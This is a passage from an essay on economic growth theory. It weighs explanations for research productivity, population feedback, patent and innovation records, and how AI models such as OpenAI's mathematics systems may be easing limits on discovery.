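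Growth returns to this rate after any disturbance. If N grows by more than 3% for a while, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top and growth slows. If N grows by less, growth speeds up. Steady growth required an exact balance between new items and losses in the TAP equation, and a particular speed of ageing in the case of obsolescence. Here, changing a parameter changes the rate but leaves growth steady. With φ = 0.5, productivity in the example would grow by 4% a year.

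That flexibility also makes the parameters hard to measure. If λ is 1, φ is 0.5 and β is 4, the same 4% growth in research again gives 2% productivity growth. Jones therefore applies the equation directly to productivity and sets λ to 1. With US data, this gives a φ of about −2, so each time productivity doubles, a researcher adds a quarter as much to it as before.

If the number of researchers sets the pace, population growth has to be explained in turn. Steady growth requires a linear equation, and here that equation describes population, which grows in proportion to its size. Jones argues that this linearity is natural because cells, bacteria and humans all reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Some bacteria double every 20 minutes, and with unlimited food a colony would match the mass of the Earth within two days. But biology explains only why the exponent in the equation is one,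 not why the percentage growth rate should stay constant, and the human rate has varied enormously.

### Romer's constant number of researchers

In Romer's 1990 model, technology can grow at a steady rate without population growth. The model sets φ and λ to 1, so the growth rate of technology is αR. If a million researchers produce 2% growth this year, the same number will produce 2% growth every year.

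The model requires φ to be exactly 1, a restriction that semi-endogenous theory avoids. It also predicts that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, so the 23-fold increase in US research that Bloom and colleagues measured should have raised growth from 2% to 46%.

Defenders of constant research productivity answered in the late 1990s that researchers might be spreading out over more products, an argument Jones (2023) describes in the lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points*. If the number of products rises as fast as the number of researchers, each product keeps the same number of researchers and improves at the same rate. Total research then increases without speeding up growth, even though research on each product is as productive as ever.

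This argument cannot explain why research productivity also fell within single products, such as chips. Evidence from a few technologies is not enough to reject it for the whole economy, but it also requires the number of products to grow exactly as fast as the number of researchers, and there is no strong reason given for why that should happen.

More schooling can make researchers much more productive, but the gain comes only once. If each year of schooling makes people 5% more productive, 20 years makes them about 2.7 times as productive. For better researchers to sustain growth in place of more researchers, each generation would have to learn faster than the last, in exact proportion to what its parents knew. Jones finds essentially no evidence for this. It would also imply that the United States, with its high level of schooling, should have kept growing faster than other countries throughout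 the twentieth century.

### When more people meant faster growth

For most of history, technology itself determined how many people there were to invent things. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes, like Malthus, that better technology feeds more people instead of making each of them richer. A better plough raises income for a while, the population grows, and the extra mouths bring income per person back to where it was. He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast. With L for population and c for a constant, this gives

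dL/dt = cL².

This is the pair equation with people in place of inventions, and it gives hyperbolic growth without any combination of ideas.

World population did grow faster as it got larger. In Kremer's data, it grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, about 0.04% a year from then until AD 1, 0.07% a year from then until 1600, and 2% a year in the 1960s. Across the record, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. Ancient population figures are rough, but random errors in them would tend to hide this relationship, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too high.

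Technology might also have sped up by itself, with population growing as a result. Kremer calculates that φ would then have to be about 4. He estimates that technology doubled in the decades after the Second World War, which with φ = 4 would have raised its growth rate eightfold, but the growth rate did not rise nearly that much. This counts against any account in which inventions multiply without more inventors, including the TAP equation, unless φ dropped sharply in modern times. Kremer thinks that unlikely, because inventors now rely more on systematic science and less on tinkering.

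Comparing countries doesn't test the theory, because ideas cross borders. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it could use technologies from at least as many inventors. Kremer therefore looks at regions that had almost no contact with each other after the last ice age, when rising seas covered the land bridges between them. If they started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more people and should have advanced faster. The table gives his figures for about 1500.

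| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

The level of technology follows the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area made no difference, the chance of the four regions that still had people falling in this order would be one in 24.

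This pattern is suggestive, but it covers only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia, for instance, had many more large animals that people could domesticate. The model also fits the Americas poorly. When Kremer chooses the research constant to match the Old World, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table.

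### How the feedback ended

There is a limit to how fast population can grow, but technology in this model keeps accelerating. At some point, better technology raises output faster than births can raise population, and income per person starts to climb. Kremer then relies on a well-documented change in behavior as incomes rise. In poor societies, population growth increases with income, but in richer ones families have fewer children because parents' time is worth more and education matters more.

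From then on, better technology no longer leads to faster population growth. If φ is below 1 and the share of people in research stays constant, the growth rate of technology settles at λ/(1−φ) times the remaining rate of population growth. One mechanism therefore explains the slow start, the take-off and the steady growth since. The low-success account could not explain why the acceleration stopped.

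The dates fit less well, because world population growth kept rising until the 1960s, while US income had been growing steadily since the 1870s. This may be partly because most research took place in a few rich countries, where birth rates fell earlier.

It is also unclear whether one value of φ fits both periods. If φ is 0 and land accounts for a third of production, historical population growth should have risen with population to the power 2/3, which is still a strong acceleration. With the modern estimate of −2, the exponent is zero and growth does not accelerate. A φ of −2 is still compatible with acceleration if land mattered little, since Kremer's formula gives an exponent of 0.7 when land's share is only a tenth. His own estimate of φ is 0.4, but it assumes that research effort grows only as fast as population, at 1% a year, when it has actually grown several times as fast.

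### Longer training and larger teams

The research equation includes the number of researchers but not the time each one needs to reach the frontier. *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?* (Benjamin Jones, 2010) sums up the evidence for what Jones calls the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers must either study longer or learn a smaller part of it. Journals published 941,000 articles in 2006, and that number was growing by 5.5% a year. For someone who reads a fixed number of articles, the share of each year's articles they can read therefore shrinks by about 5% a year.

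Between 1985 and 1999, US inventors' age at their first patent rose at a rate of 6.6 years per century. That period is short, but data on Nobel Prize winners cover more than a century and look similar. The winners' average age when they did their prize-winning work rose by almost six years over the twentieth century, although about half of that increase reflects the ageing of scientists as a group. Three quarters of those who did such work before 1900 had a doctorate by age 25, compared with one fifth of those who did it after 1980.

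Inventors have also specialized. In 34 of 36 areas of technology, those working alone became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next. Inventors working in teams switched as often as before, so teams seem to make up for their members' specialization. Average team size grew by 15 to 20% a decade in science and engineering, the social sciences, and patents.

While physicists were developing quantum mechanics in the first decades of the twentieth century, they finished their doctorates and made their great discoveries at younger ages. Both ages rose again once the theory was established, and in other fields they rose throughout. A new theory can thus make old knowledge unnecessary and shorten training. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes this point more generally, noting that chemists no longer need alchemy. According to UCLA Anderson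 Review, the researcher Christopher Esposito argues that growth models may overstate the stock of knowledge and the educational burden because they ignore how quickly ideas lose their value. Still, training times have risen over the long run, so old knowledge has not become unnecessary as fast as new knowledge has accumulated.

Recent data show the growth of teams more clearly than they show individual researchers narrowing their range. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, studied about 48,000 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by 37% and each paper covered a slightly narrower range of topics. The range of topics that established researchers had worked on in the previous five years barely changed. If individuals are no longer narrowing their range, something else must be making teams larger, perhaps bigger projects or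 easier communication. They found no systematic break from earlier trends after 2022, and fields that already used more AI did not clearly change more than others.

Over a longer period, individual scientists did become more specialized. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish more. Between 1900 and 2020, the share of generalists among new scientists fell in all ten disciplines studied. Generalists publish less, but their papers are more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive, meaning that later work cites them in place of what came before. Generalists late in their careers are about as disruptive as specialists at the start of theirs. Specialization may therefore have drawbacks beyond extra years of study. The growth of knowledge may not be the only reason generalists have become rarer, since scientists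 also tend to resemble their supervisors and careers reward frequent publication.

In the research equation, a heavier burden of knowledge means a lower φ. The measurable burden seems too small to explain most of the fall in research productivity. The average patent team grew by about 1.1% a year after 1975. Even if teams had grown at that rate for 80 years, the additional members had contributed nothing, and every inventor had lost five years of a 40-year career, output per researcher would have fallen by a factor of less than three. Bloom and colleagues found a 41-fold fall in research productivity.

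### Growth on borrowed time

Research effort has grown much faster than population because a larger share of people, in more countries, now do research. That share can't rise forever. If it starts at 1% and grows by 3% a year, everyone will be a researcher in about 155 years.

Charles Jones estimates how much of US growth since the 1950s came from sources of this kind. He assumes that a 1% increase in the number of researchers eventually raises income per person by a third of a percent.

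| Source | Contribution to annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rising share of people in research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of talent, as barriers to women and minorities fell | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Only the contribution of population growth can last. Jones concludes that the long-run growth rate is about 0.3% and that growth must slow down unless something changes. Population growth, which makes growth steady in the long run in this theory, accounts for less than a fifth of the growth economists observed. The rest came from temporary sources, and the theory doesn't explain why they added up to a nearly constant total.

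The slowdown could take a long time. Suppose that research growth in the earlier example drops from 4% a year to 1%, the rate of population growth. Productivity growth then heads from 2% toward 0.5%. Jones derives the time it takes to get halfway:

t = ln(1 + g*/g₀)/((1−φ)g*),

where g₀ is the old growth rate of N and g* the new one. With g₀ = 3% and g* = 0.75%, this is about 30 years, after which productivity still grows by 1.25% a year.

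Growth in the number of researchers has slowed. In the United States, the number grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018, according to Jones's slides. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Worldwide it barely fell, from 3.2% (measured from 1991) to 3.0%, because research kept expanding quickly in other countries.

Much talent is still unused. China and India each have as many people as the United States, Europe and Japan combined, and only 12% of inventors were women in 2016, up from 3% in 1976. On Jones's assumption, tripling the number of researchers would raise incomes by about 40%. Spread over a century, that gain would add a little under 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. This would more than double his long-run rate but leave it far below 2%.

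If population shrinks, even slow growth eventually ends. Women in high-income countries now have fewer than two children on average, which is too few to keep the population constant without immigration. Suppose that the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage η each year. With φ = 0, the stock of ingredients then approaches a ceiling:

N* = N₀(1 + g₀/(λη)).

In the example, if the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, N can grow only to five times its present level, and productivity to slightly less than three times. Technology also has a limit in Romer's model. If growth starts at 2% and the number of researchers again falls by 1% a year, technology levels off at about 7.4 times its starting level.

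A population decline could become permanent if a society waits too long to respond. In Jones's work on falling populations, as *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* summarizes it, a society that has shrunk too far may no longer find it worthwhile to restart growth by having more children, because new ideas have become too hard for so few people to find. These forecasts assume that only people do research, which AI may change.

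## What records of inventions say about the rival explanations

All five limits can keep income from exploding, so income figures give little evidence for one over another. Records of individual inventions are more useful because the explanations differ on how many inventions to expect, how large each one should be and what inventors make them from.

### Does invention rise in proportion to past inventions?

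If a firm tried every pair of things it had already made, its yearly output of new products would rise with the square of its past output. Taalbi tested this prediction on products that reached the market. He collected them only from edited articles in two Swedish engineering journals, leaving out advertisements and notices based on press releases. This gave him 3,086 innovations, which 1,493 organizations launched between 1908 and 2016. The list includes 54 of the 71 major engineering innovations in one independent survey and 40 of the 49 in another.

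In his main regression, the number of new innovations per year is proportional to the number of past innovations raised to the power 0.997, with a margin of error of about 0.04. An organization with 20 past innovations thus launched new ones about twice as often as one with 10. On average, each past innovation added about 0.02 new ones a year, so an organization with 10 launched a new one about every five years. At that rate, the number of innovations grows exponentially, by about 2% a year.

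Organizations with only a few innovations behind them followed a steeper curve, with an exponent of about 1.5. Taalbi's model can explain this. Let k be an organization's total of past innovations and D the number of different product types among them. If the organization can try all sets of m product types, the number of improvements within its reach is proportional to (k/D) × D^m. In the Swedish data D grows like k^0.587, so the exponent of k is

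1 + 0.587(m − 1).

For pairs this is 1.59, close to the early figure in the data. Taalbi argues that money and staff later limit how many technologies an organization can search at once. He gets the proportional relation by assuming that the set of technologies it searches then grows at a constant percentage rate. As in Weitzman's model, the steady growth comes mainly from an assumption about resources rather than from combination.

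The exponent falls to 0.65 when Taalbi first averages the data over all organizations with the same number of past innovations. It rises to between 0.86 and 1.02 when he accounts for how widely and how persistently organizations search, but these estimates have error margins of about 0.4. Data from all 15 Swedish trade journals he has for the years since 1970 show a similar gap, with an exponent of 0.97 in the main regression and 0.70 in the averages.

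Proportionality could also have a simpler cause. Suppose every organization launches products at its own constant rate, one a year at a large company and one every ten years at a small one. After 30 years, the large company has 30 past innovations and the small one has 3, and the large one still launches ten times as many a year. A regression would give an exponent near one even though past innovations had no effect on new ones. Taalbi's various regressions control for age, calendar year and search habits, but not for lasting differences between organizations, such as size. This gap undermines the evidence for exponential growth, because each company's total in the example rises in a straight line. The evidence against runaway growth still holds, because an exponent of 1.5 or 2 would show up in the regressions despite such differences.

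The result also applies to individual organizations, not to the economy as a whole. The data cover 1,493 organizations, so almost half of the 3,086 innovations were an organization's first in the data. Taalbi notes that a country's total could grow faster than in proportion to its past total if the number of inventors or firms keeps rising.

A new dataset on countries goes back much further. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used large language models to pick out 54,079 innovations from English Wikipedia articles and record when and where each first worked. The list ends in 1999 because later inventions may not have been written up yet. The number of innovations worldwide rises sharply from the eighteenth century onward. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries at a time, with less than a tenth of the world's people,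 produced half of all innovations.

Innovations per head have stagnated in the United Kingdom since the first Industrial Revolution and in Germany since the 1930s, while they kept rising in the United States. If invention rose more than proportionally with a country's own past inventions, the early leader should have stayed ahead. But ideas cross borders, so a country's inventors can combine far more than its own inventions, and Buera and colleagues find that other countries grow faster after the leading country innovates more. The uneven record also counts against a simple explanation like Kremer's, based on the number of potential inventors. Canada and Australia are rich although they have always had few innovations per head.

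### Has the flow of valuable ideas stayed constant?

Growth can be steady with a constant number of records a year if the tail is thick, as in Kortum's model, but that number must grow exponentially if the tail is thin, as in Jones's. If productivity grows by 2% a year, Jones's model implies that the yearly number of valuable ideas grows by 2% with an exponential tail and by 4% with a normal one.

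The patent data available when Kortum wrote supported his explanation. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. The following growth rates come from Jones, who updates this series and adds others.

| Series | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to US inventors | 1915–1985 | about 0% |
| Patents to US inventors | 1985–2019 | 4.6% |
| Breakthrough patents | 1900–1980 | 1.7% |
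| Breakthrough patents | 1980–2002 | 10% |
| Breakthrough patents, without computers and electronics | 1950–2002 | 2.0% |
| Academic publications | 1970–2020 | 3.3–4.4% |

In 2019 the US patent office granted 390,000 patents, 52% of them to foreign inventors. Jones thinks the total is the right measure, because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. He calculates that in Kortum's model, the rise in patents would have made the US economy grow about eight times as fast.

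However, legal reforms since about 1980 may have encouraged firms to patent inventions they would previously have left unpatented. Jones therefore also looks at 129 classes of technology between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge. Patenting grew in 121 of them, by a weighted average of 3.6% a year, and fell mainly in industries that were shrinking or moving abroad, such as leather and railways. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because patents to US inventors barely grew over those decades. Most of the increase must have come from foreigners, who may have been inventing more or may only have become more interested in protecting their inventions in the American market.

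Patent law should affect breakthrough patents less, because inventors would probably have patented a major advance under any rules. But researchers identify these patents by comparing texts, and the results depend heavily on the method. In *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on pairs of patents whose similarity they could establish in other ways. The traditional method, which counts words and gives rare words more weight, performed worst in every test. It treats a nineteenth-century patent for a "velocipede" and a modern one for a "bicycle" as unrelated because the words differ. The breakthrough series uses a variant of this method, so some of its apparent novelty could be new vocabulary. Ganguli and colleagues still accept that breakthroughs have become more common.

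Patent records also provide a rough measure of patenting habits. Between 1976 and 2023 the number of US patents grew by 3.9% a year, but the number of different firms, institutions and individuals receiving them grew by only 2.0%. The difference arose mainly after 1999, when business methods became popular subjects for patents and many firms built portfolios to defend themselves in court. Up to half of the growth in patents could therefore reflect more filings per owner, though some owners have surely become more inventive too.

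Changes in patent law can't explain the growth in publications, but a publication is further from a valuable idea than a patent is, and scientists have career reasons to publish more papers. The Wikipedia data of Buera and colleagues avoid both problems. In those data, US innovations per head rose substantially over two centuries, and since the population also grew, the yearly total must have risen even faster. The dataset leaves out proposals that never worked, so it is closer to realized innovation than a patent count. But it may overstate the growth, because minor devices from the 1980s are more likely to have an article than minor devices from the 1880s. Buera and colleagues compared their counts with patents only across countries and for recent decades, which doesn't test the long-run trend.

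A rising flow of ideas therefore looks more likely than a constant one, but the timing fits neither model well. The yearly number of breakthroughs was roughly stable from 1950 to 1980, while incomes grew quickly. It then rose about eightfold by 2002 without a matching rise in income growth. Jones suggests that the mismatch comes from long, variable delays and measurement problems. Over the whole half-century, breakthroughs grew by an average of 3.9% a year, about as fast as US research spending, as the simplest version of his model predicts. But from 1950 to 1980, research expanded without a similar rise in breakthroughs.

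### New parts or new combinations

A rising flow of inventions could come from new parts or from new arrangements of old ones. As evidence for combination, Jones cites the rising share of US patents with a novel combination, which Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas measured, and patent research by Youn and colleagues (2015). But the share of patents with a novel combination depends on how the patent office labels technologies, and the number of labels per patent has also risen. A patent with two labels contains one pair that could be new, while a patent with five contains ten. The share could therefore rise even if inventors worked as before.

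Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, avoids this problem by using chemistry instead of patent labels. The molecules in most drugs contain functional groups, small clusters of atoms that determine how the molecule behaves. Software can detect which groups any molecule contains. Teng counts a drug as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug had, and as a recombination if it combines known groups in a new way. He applies this method to patented anti-allergy drugs, which have fairly simple molecules and which companies have developed steadily since the 1930s.

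Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs recombined groups that had been used before, 13% contained a new group, and 8% did neither. In 35% of all new drugs, a company recombined groups it had already used, and in 44% it took at least one group from another company. Novel drugs became rarer over time. Companies that had worked with more groups developed more drugs, and they relied more on their own earlier groups and less on those of other companies.

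These percentages understate the importance of new parts. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group raised the company's share price more and received more citations from later patents. A new group also makes further recombinations possible. In Teng's growth model, rewarding new groups raises growth strongly for a while, but only rewards for recombination raise it permanently. Without recombination, growth falls by 80% at first and eventually to zero, because companies keep finding groups that someone else has already found. The last result follows from the assumption that unknown groups become ever harder to find, which is plausible for stable clusters of atoms but less obviously true of technology in general. It is also hard to generalize from one type of medicine, and many of the molecules Teng counts as drugs never reached patients.

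Swedish firms show a similar pattern. The number of product types an organization has made grows roughly as its number of innovations raised to the power 0.587, so an organization with 10 innovations has made about four types and one with 100 has made about 15. The chance that the next innovation is a new type falls from about 23% to 9%. Taalbi also looks at which products lead to which others. Of the 5,112 possible links from one of the 72 product types to another, only 335 are stronger than the products' overall popularity would predict. Pulp and paper producers and shipbuilders had far fewer routes into new fields than steel and radio producers did. A count of all possible pairs therefore greatly exaggerates what a real firm can do next.

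The slow growth of parts is a problem for Jones's model, in which ingredients must multiply as fast as useful ideas. New chemical groups have become rarer relative to new drugs, and for most of the twentieth century patents multiplied much faster than technology codes. Jones could answer that these categories are too coarse and that every successful invention is a new ingredient. The transistor, for instance, is a far more useful part than the materials that went into it. But under that definition, ingredients are almost as hard to count as ideas, which makes the model difficult to test.

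### Why research productivity falls

On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a patent on the telephone. Such competing claims were common enough that the US patent office had a name for them, "interferences", and a procedure for deciding who came first. Ganguli and colleagues used archive registers and later statistics to work out how often they happened. Interferences affected 2.7% of patents between 1864 and 1901, 1.4% around 1960, 0.3% in the 1980s and early 1990s, and 0.05% between 1998 and 2014.

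Patent texts lead to the same conclusion. Ganguli and colleagues used a language model to place the claims of more than 11 million patents, from 1836 to 2023, in a space where similar inventions lie close together. The average similarity between patents from the same year fell by about 1.5 standard deviations between the 1840s and 1980. It also fell within individual fields, so new fields don't fully explain the decline. Similarity rose a little after 1999, but much of this rise disappears when they count only one patent per owner per year. The result depends heavily on the method, because traditional word counting shows a rise of 1.5 standard deviations where the language model shows a fall.

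Falling similarity is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers are crowding around a shrinking pool of opportunities. If they were, they should duplicate each other's work more often, since research effort is 23 times what it was in the 1930s. Inventors may have become better at finding out what others are doing, and lawyers better at wording claims to avoid overlap, but these improvements would have to prevent or hide a very large amount of duplication to explain a fall of 98%.

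To explain the trend, Ganguli and colleagues imagine inventors spread around a circle whose circumference H is the range of possible projects. An invention is most useful to firms at the same point on the circle and loses value with distance. Each inventor pays a fixed cost f to reach the frontier of knowledge, and enters only if sales to nearby firms cover it. The distance between neighboring inventors is then

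d = √(f/(τ − 1/(2γ))),

where τ is the loss of value per unit of distance and γ reflects how expensive it is to improve an idea. If the fixed cost quadruples, inventors need twice as much territory each.

In the main version, the fixed cost rises in proportion to H because there is more to learn. If H quadruples, the number of inventors and the distance between them both double. Each inventor also aims for an idea twice as good, which costs four times as much in total. Research spending therefore rises eightfold while the quality of an idea only doubles, so research productivity falls. Inventors also learn less from each other when they are further apart.

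Ganguli and colleagues use this model to break down the fall in research productivity, which they estimate at 5.6% a year between 1948 and 2015.

| Source | Contribution per year (percentage points) | Attributed to spacing |
|---|---|---|
| More inventors covering more territory | 1.33 | yes |
| More investment per inventor | 0.92 | yes |
| Weaker learning and harder adaptation | 0.11 | yes |
| Rising cost of each improvement (fishing out) | 0.92 | no |
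| Rising cost of reaching the frontier | 0.83 | no |
| Other causes of slower productivity growth | 1.49 | no |

The first three rows add up to 2.36 points, or 42% of the total. Other assumptions about costs give between 33% and 58%.

Only the 0.11 points come from an observed link between the similarity of patents and productivity growth. The other 2.25 points depend on how the model divides up the 4% annual growth in research spending. More than half of the spacing effect comes from the first row, which resembles the older argument that researchers are spreading out over more products. Without that row, spacing would explain about 18% of the fall. The model also requires the range of possible projects to grow by about 2.7% a year, whereas a direct estimate from the patent texts is about 0.5%. Ganguli and colleagues regard that estimate as a lower bound because it uses just seven of the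 more than 1,000 dimensions the language model uses to represent each patent.

Even so, the model strengthens the case for the burden of knowledge. Longer training and larger teams had seemed too small a burden to explain most of the fall in research productivity. In the model, the growing effort needed to reach the frontier directly explains only about 15% of the fall, but it also drives inventors apart, so its total effect is larger.

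### How records advance within one field

Kortum and Jones both treat progress as a series of independent draws from a fixed distribution. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, tested this assumption on 6.8 million attempts, including failures, at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields. They checked which attempts beat the best result so far. The tasks include raising the temperature at which a family of materials becomes superconducting, improving models of protein structures, winning data science contests and driving faster laps on a Formula 1 circuit.

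Yin and Wang found that in all nine fields, the number of records grows faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts, n, but more slowly than n itself. Independent draws would produce logarithmic growth, while growth proportional to n would require every attempt to have the same chance of setting a record. Records also come in clusters. The longer a field has gone without a record, the longer the next one usually takes. If draws were independent, the length of a stall would not help predict how much longer it will last.

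They explain this with a model in which a solution has many components, each with its own score. Sometimes an innovator starts again from scratch and draws new scores for every component. Otherwise the innovator keeps the best existing solution, redraws one component until it improves, and then moves on to the next. Each success thus opens up a component that nobody has worked on for a while and that is easier to improve. The number of records is then roughly

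S ≈ p × n/ln n + (1 − p) × ln n,

where p is the share of attempts that refine the existing best. For 10,000 attempts, ln n is about 9 and n/ln n is about 1,100, so refinement produces nearly all the records unless it is very rare. The chance that an attempt sets a record falls only like 1/ln n. It roughly halves between the hundredth attempt and the ten-thousandth, while with independent draws it would fall a hundredfold.

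A rule change in a series of programming contests offers a test of this mechanism. In some contests everyone could see the leading solutions at all times, and in later ones the organizers hid them for the first two days. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the best solution. In data science contests with hidden solutions, the current record holder kept setting records at an almost constant rate, while everyone else's chances of setting one fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, as with independent draws.

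These results show how often records are set but not how large the improvements are, so a field could set records often and still grow more slowly each year if the improvements shrank fast enough. Also, 85% of all attempts come from data science contests on the platform Kaggle, where an entry is much cheaper to test than a drug. But the pattern also holds for superconductors and protein structures, where testing takes laboratory work.

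The economy as a whole can grow steadily despite these bursts, because the average of thousands of fields can be smooth if they stall and surge at different times.

### Which explanations the findings favor

The table lists the explanations that fit each finding and those that have difficulty with it.

| Finding | Fits | Hard to reconcile with |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations innovate in proportion to past innovations | Costly testing, limited staff | Unlimited combination, as in the TAP equation |
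| The flow of valuable ideas has probably risen | Thin tails with many combinations | Kortum's constant flow, fast obsolescence |
| Most new drugs and patents recombine known parts | Abundant combinations, with a limit elsewhere | A shortage of combinations |
| Inventors rarely collide any more | A growing range of projects, the burden of knowledge | Crowding around a shrinking pool |
| Records within a field come faster than chance would allow | Learning from the current best | Independent draws from a fixed distribution |

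Fast obsolescence fits the records worst. It predicts that the number of new inventions per year levels off, but in most of the series that number rises, and most older technologies are still in use as parts. The evidence also goes against the idea that low success rates have only delayed an explosion. In the TAP equation, growth is slow at first and speeds up as the stock gets larger. But the number of Swedish organizations grew faster than in proportion to the existing stock at first, and only in proportion to it later.

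Jones's model, in which the distribution of idea quality has a thin tail, fits the rising flow of ideas better than Kortum's, in which the tail is thick. But the records within single fields are a problem for both models. Both assume that the quality of each idea is drawn independently, whereas the advantage of refining the current best solution suggests that the qualities of related solutions are correlated.

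The attempts that Yin and Wang collected also help show whether growth is steady because successes are scarce or because attempts are. If people could test pairs of ideas without limit, growth would be steady only if the chance of success fell in inverse proportion to the number of useful ideas. In Yin and Wang's model, the number of records rises about fiftyfold between the hundredth attempt and the ten-thousandth, while the chance of success only halves. Progress in these fields would therefore have accelerated sharply if people could have made as many attempts as there were combinations. But each attempt took somebody's time, which favors the two explanations in which testing or the number of researchers limits growth.

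## Which limits AI has lifted so far, field by field

AI can make attempts without taking up a researcher's time, and it can help researchers choose which attempts to make. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) presents a growth model built around better choices of what to try. By then, programs had begun to predict which molecules might work as drugs.

### A better guide through the combinations

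Let N be the world's stock of ideas. One researcher can draw on only N^φ of them, where φ lies between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, that is 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1,000 out of a million, so the share within reach falls from 1% to 0.1% as knowledge grows. This is how the model represents the burden of knowledge. The ideas within reach allow

Z = 2^(N^φ)

combinations, and the researcher turns these into

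β(Z^θ − 1)/θ

discoveries a year. β is a constant, and θ measures how much additional combinations help. Once Z is large, 1% more combinations lead to about θ% more discoveries. As θ approaches zero, the formula becomes β ln Z, or 0.69βN^φ, and discoveries then rise only in proportion to the number of ideas within reach.

The table shows yearly discoveries per researcher with β = 1.

| Ideas within reach | θ = 0 | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.1 |
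|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 100 | 10,230 |
| 200 | 139 | 300 | 10.5 million |
| 400 | 277 | 1,500 | 11 trillion |

The model also covers teams. With θ = 0.01, two researchers who each know 100 different ideas make 200 discoveries a year separately and 300 together. With θ = 0, working together adds no discoveries. An AI system trained on the literature of every field resembles a very large team, so it should help most where θ is well above zero.

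AI can raise φ by finding relevant work in fields a researcher has never studied, as a search engine does. This raises growth permanently, because the long-run growth rate, as in Jones's research equation, is λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of the number of researchers. If that number grows by 1% a year and λ is 0.75, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts long-run growth from 1.5% to about 1.9%. AI can also raise θ by predicting which combinations are worth trying. Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls toward zero as knowledge accumulates, so growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate.

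They reason that every additional idea within reach doubles the number of combinations, so even a much faster computer soon falls behind. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* finds this convincing for the long run, but notes that some fields may have too many combinations for people to search but few enough for a machine. AI could speed up innovation in those fields for some time.

The argument shows that nobody can search every combination, but the model requires more than that. A good guide rejects most combinations without examining them, as a chess player does, and nobody has shown that such guidance must stop working. This matters because growth eventually accelerates without limit if θ settles at any value above zero. With a constant number of researchers, φ = 0.5 and θ = 0.01, growth slows until the stock reaches about 53,000 ideas and then speeds up. With θ = 0.001, it starts to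 speed up at about 5.3 million ideas. Agrawal and colleagues admit that the assumption that θ falls to zero appeals to them partly because it avoids unbounded growth, which would break any reasonable growth model.

The model also leaves out the resources needed for testing, so it counts a good prediction as a discovery straight away. In practice, that is nearly true in some fields but far from true in others.

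### Mathematics, where a computer can check the result

Checking a proof takes no laboratory or patients, but until recently it required expert readers. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

Proof-checking software removes much of the work of checking a proof. In the language Lean, the author writes every step in a form that a program can check against stated definitions and axioms. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they no longer have to follow the argument to know that it is correct.

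By August 2026, OpenAI had solved ten problems on which mathematicians had made no major progress for at least a decade, and its model had written a Lean proof for each. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's public prices. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not report how many other problems it had tried without success.

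Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in October a newer OpenAI model tried roughly 4,000 open problems and solved 377, about 9%. The average solution took the equivalent of three hours on ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts took just as long, each solution took about 32 hours in all. A month earlier, 10,000 AI agents had used millions of dollars' worth of computing to show that the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids can break down in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that translating that proof into Lean and verifying it took only 17 hours.

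OpenAI had Lean proofs for about half of the 377 results when it released them. Translating the proofs into Lean exposed no errors by the model, but it did expose a few in the existing mathematical literature.

Many of these results are combinations in the sense of the growth models. Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divides the AI results published up to August into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. A result from May belongs to both groups. An OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It used methods that had been standard in algebraic number theory for decades, but The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that the mathematicians involved had considered applying them to plane geometry far-fetched. This fits the idea of a higher φ,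 since few geometers know that much number theory. It also suggests that AI could slow the ageing of technologies by bringing older methods back into use, although one example can't establish a trend.

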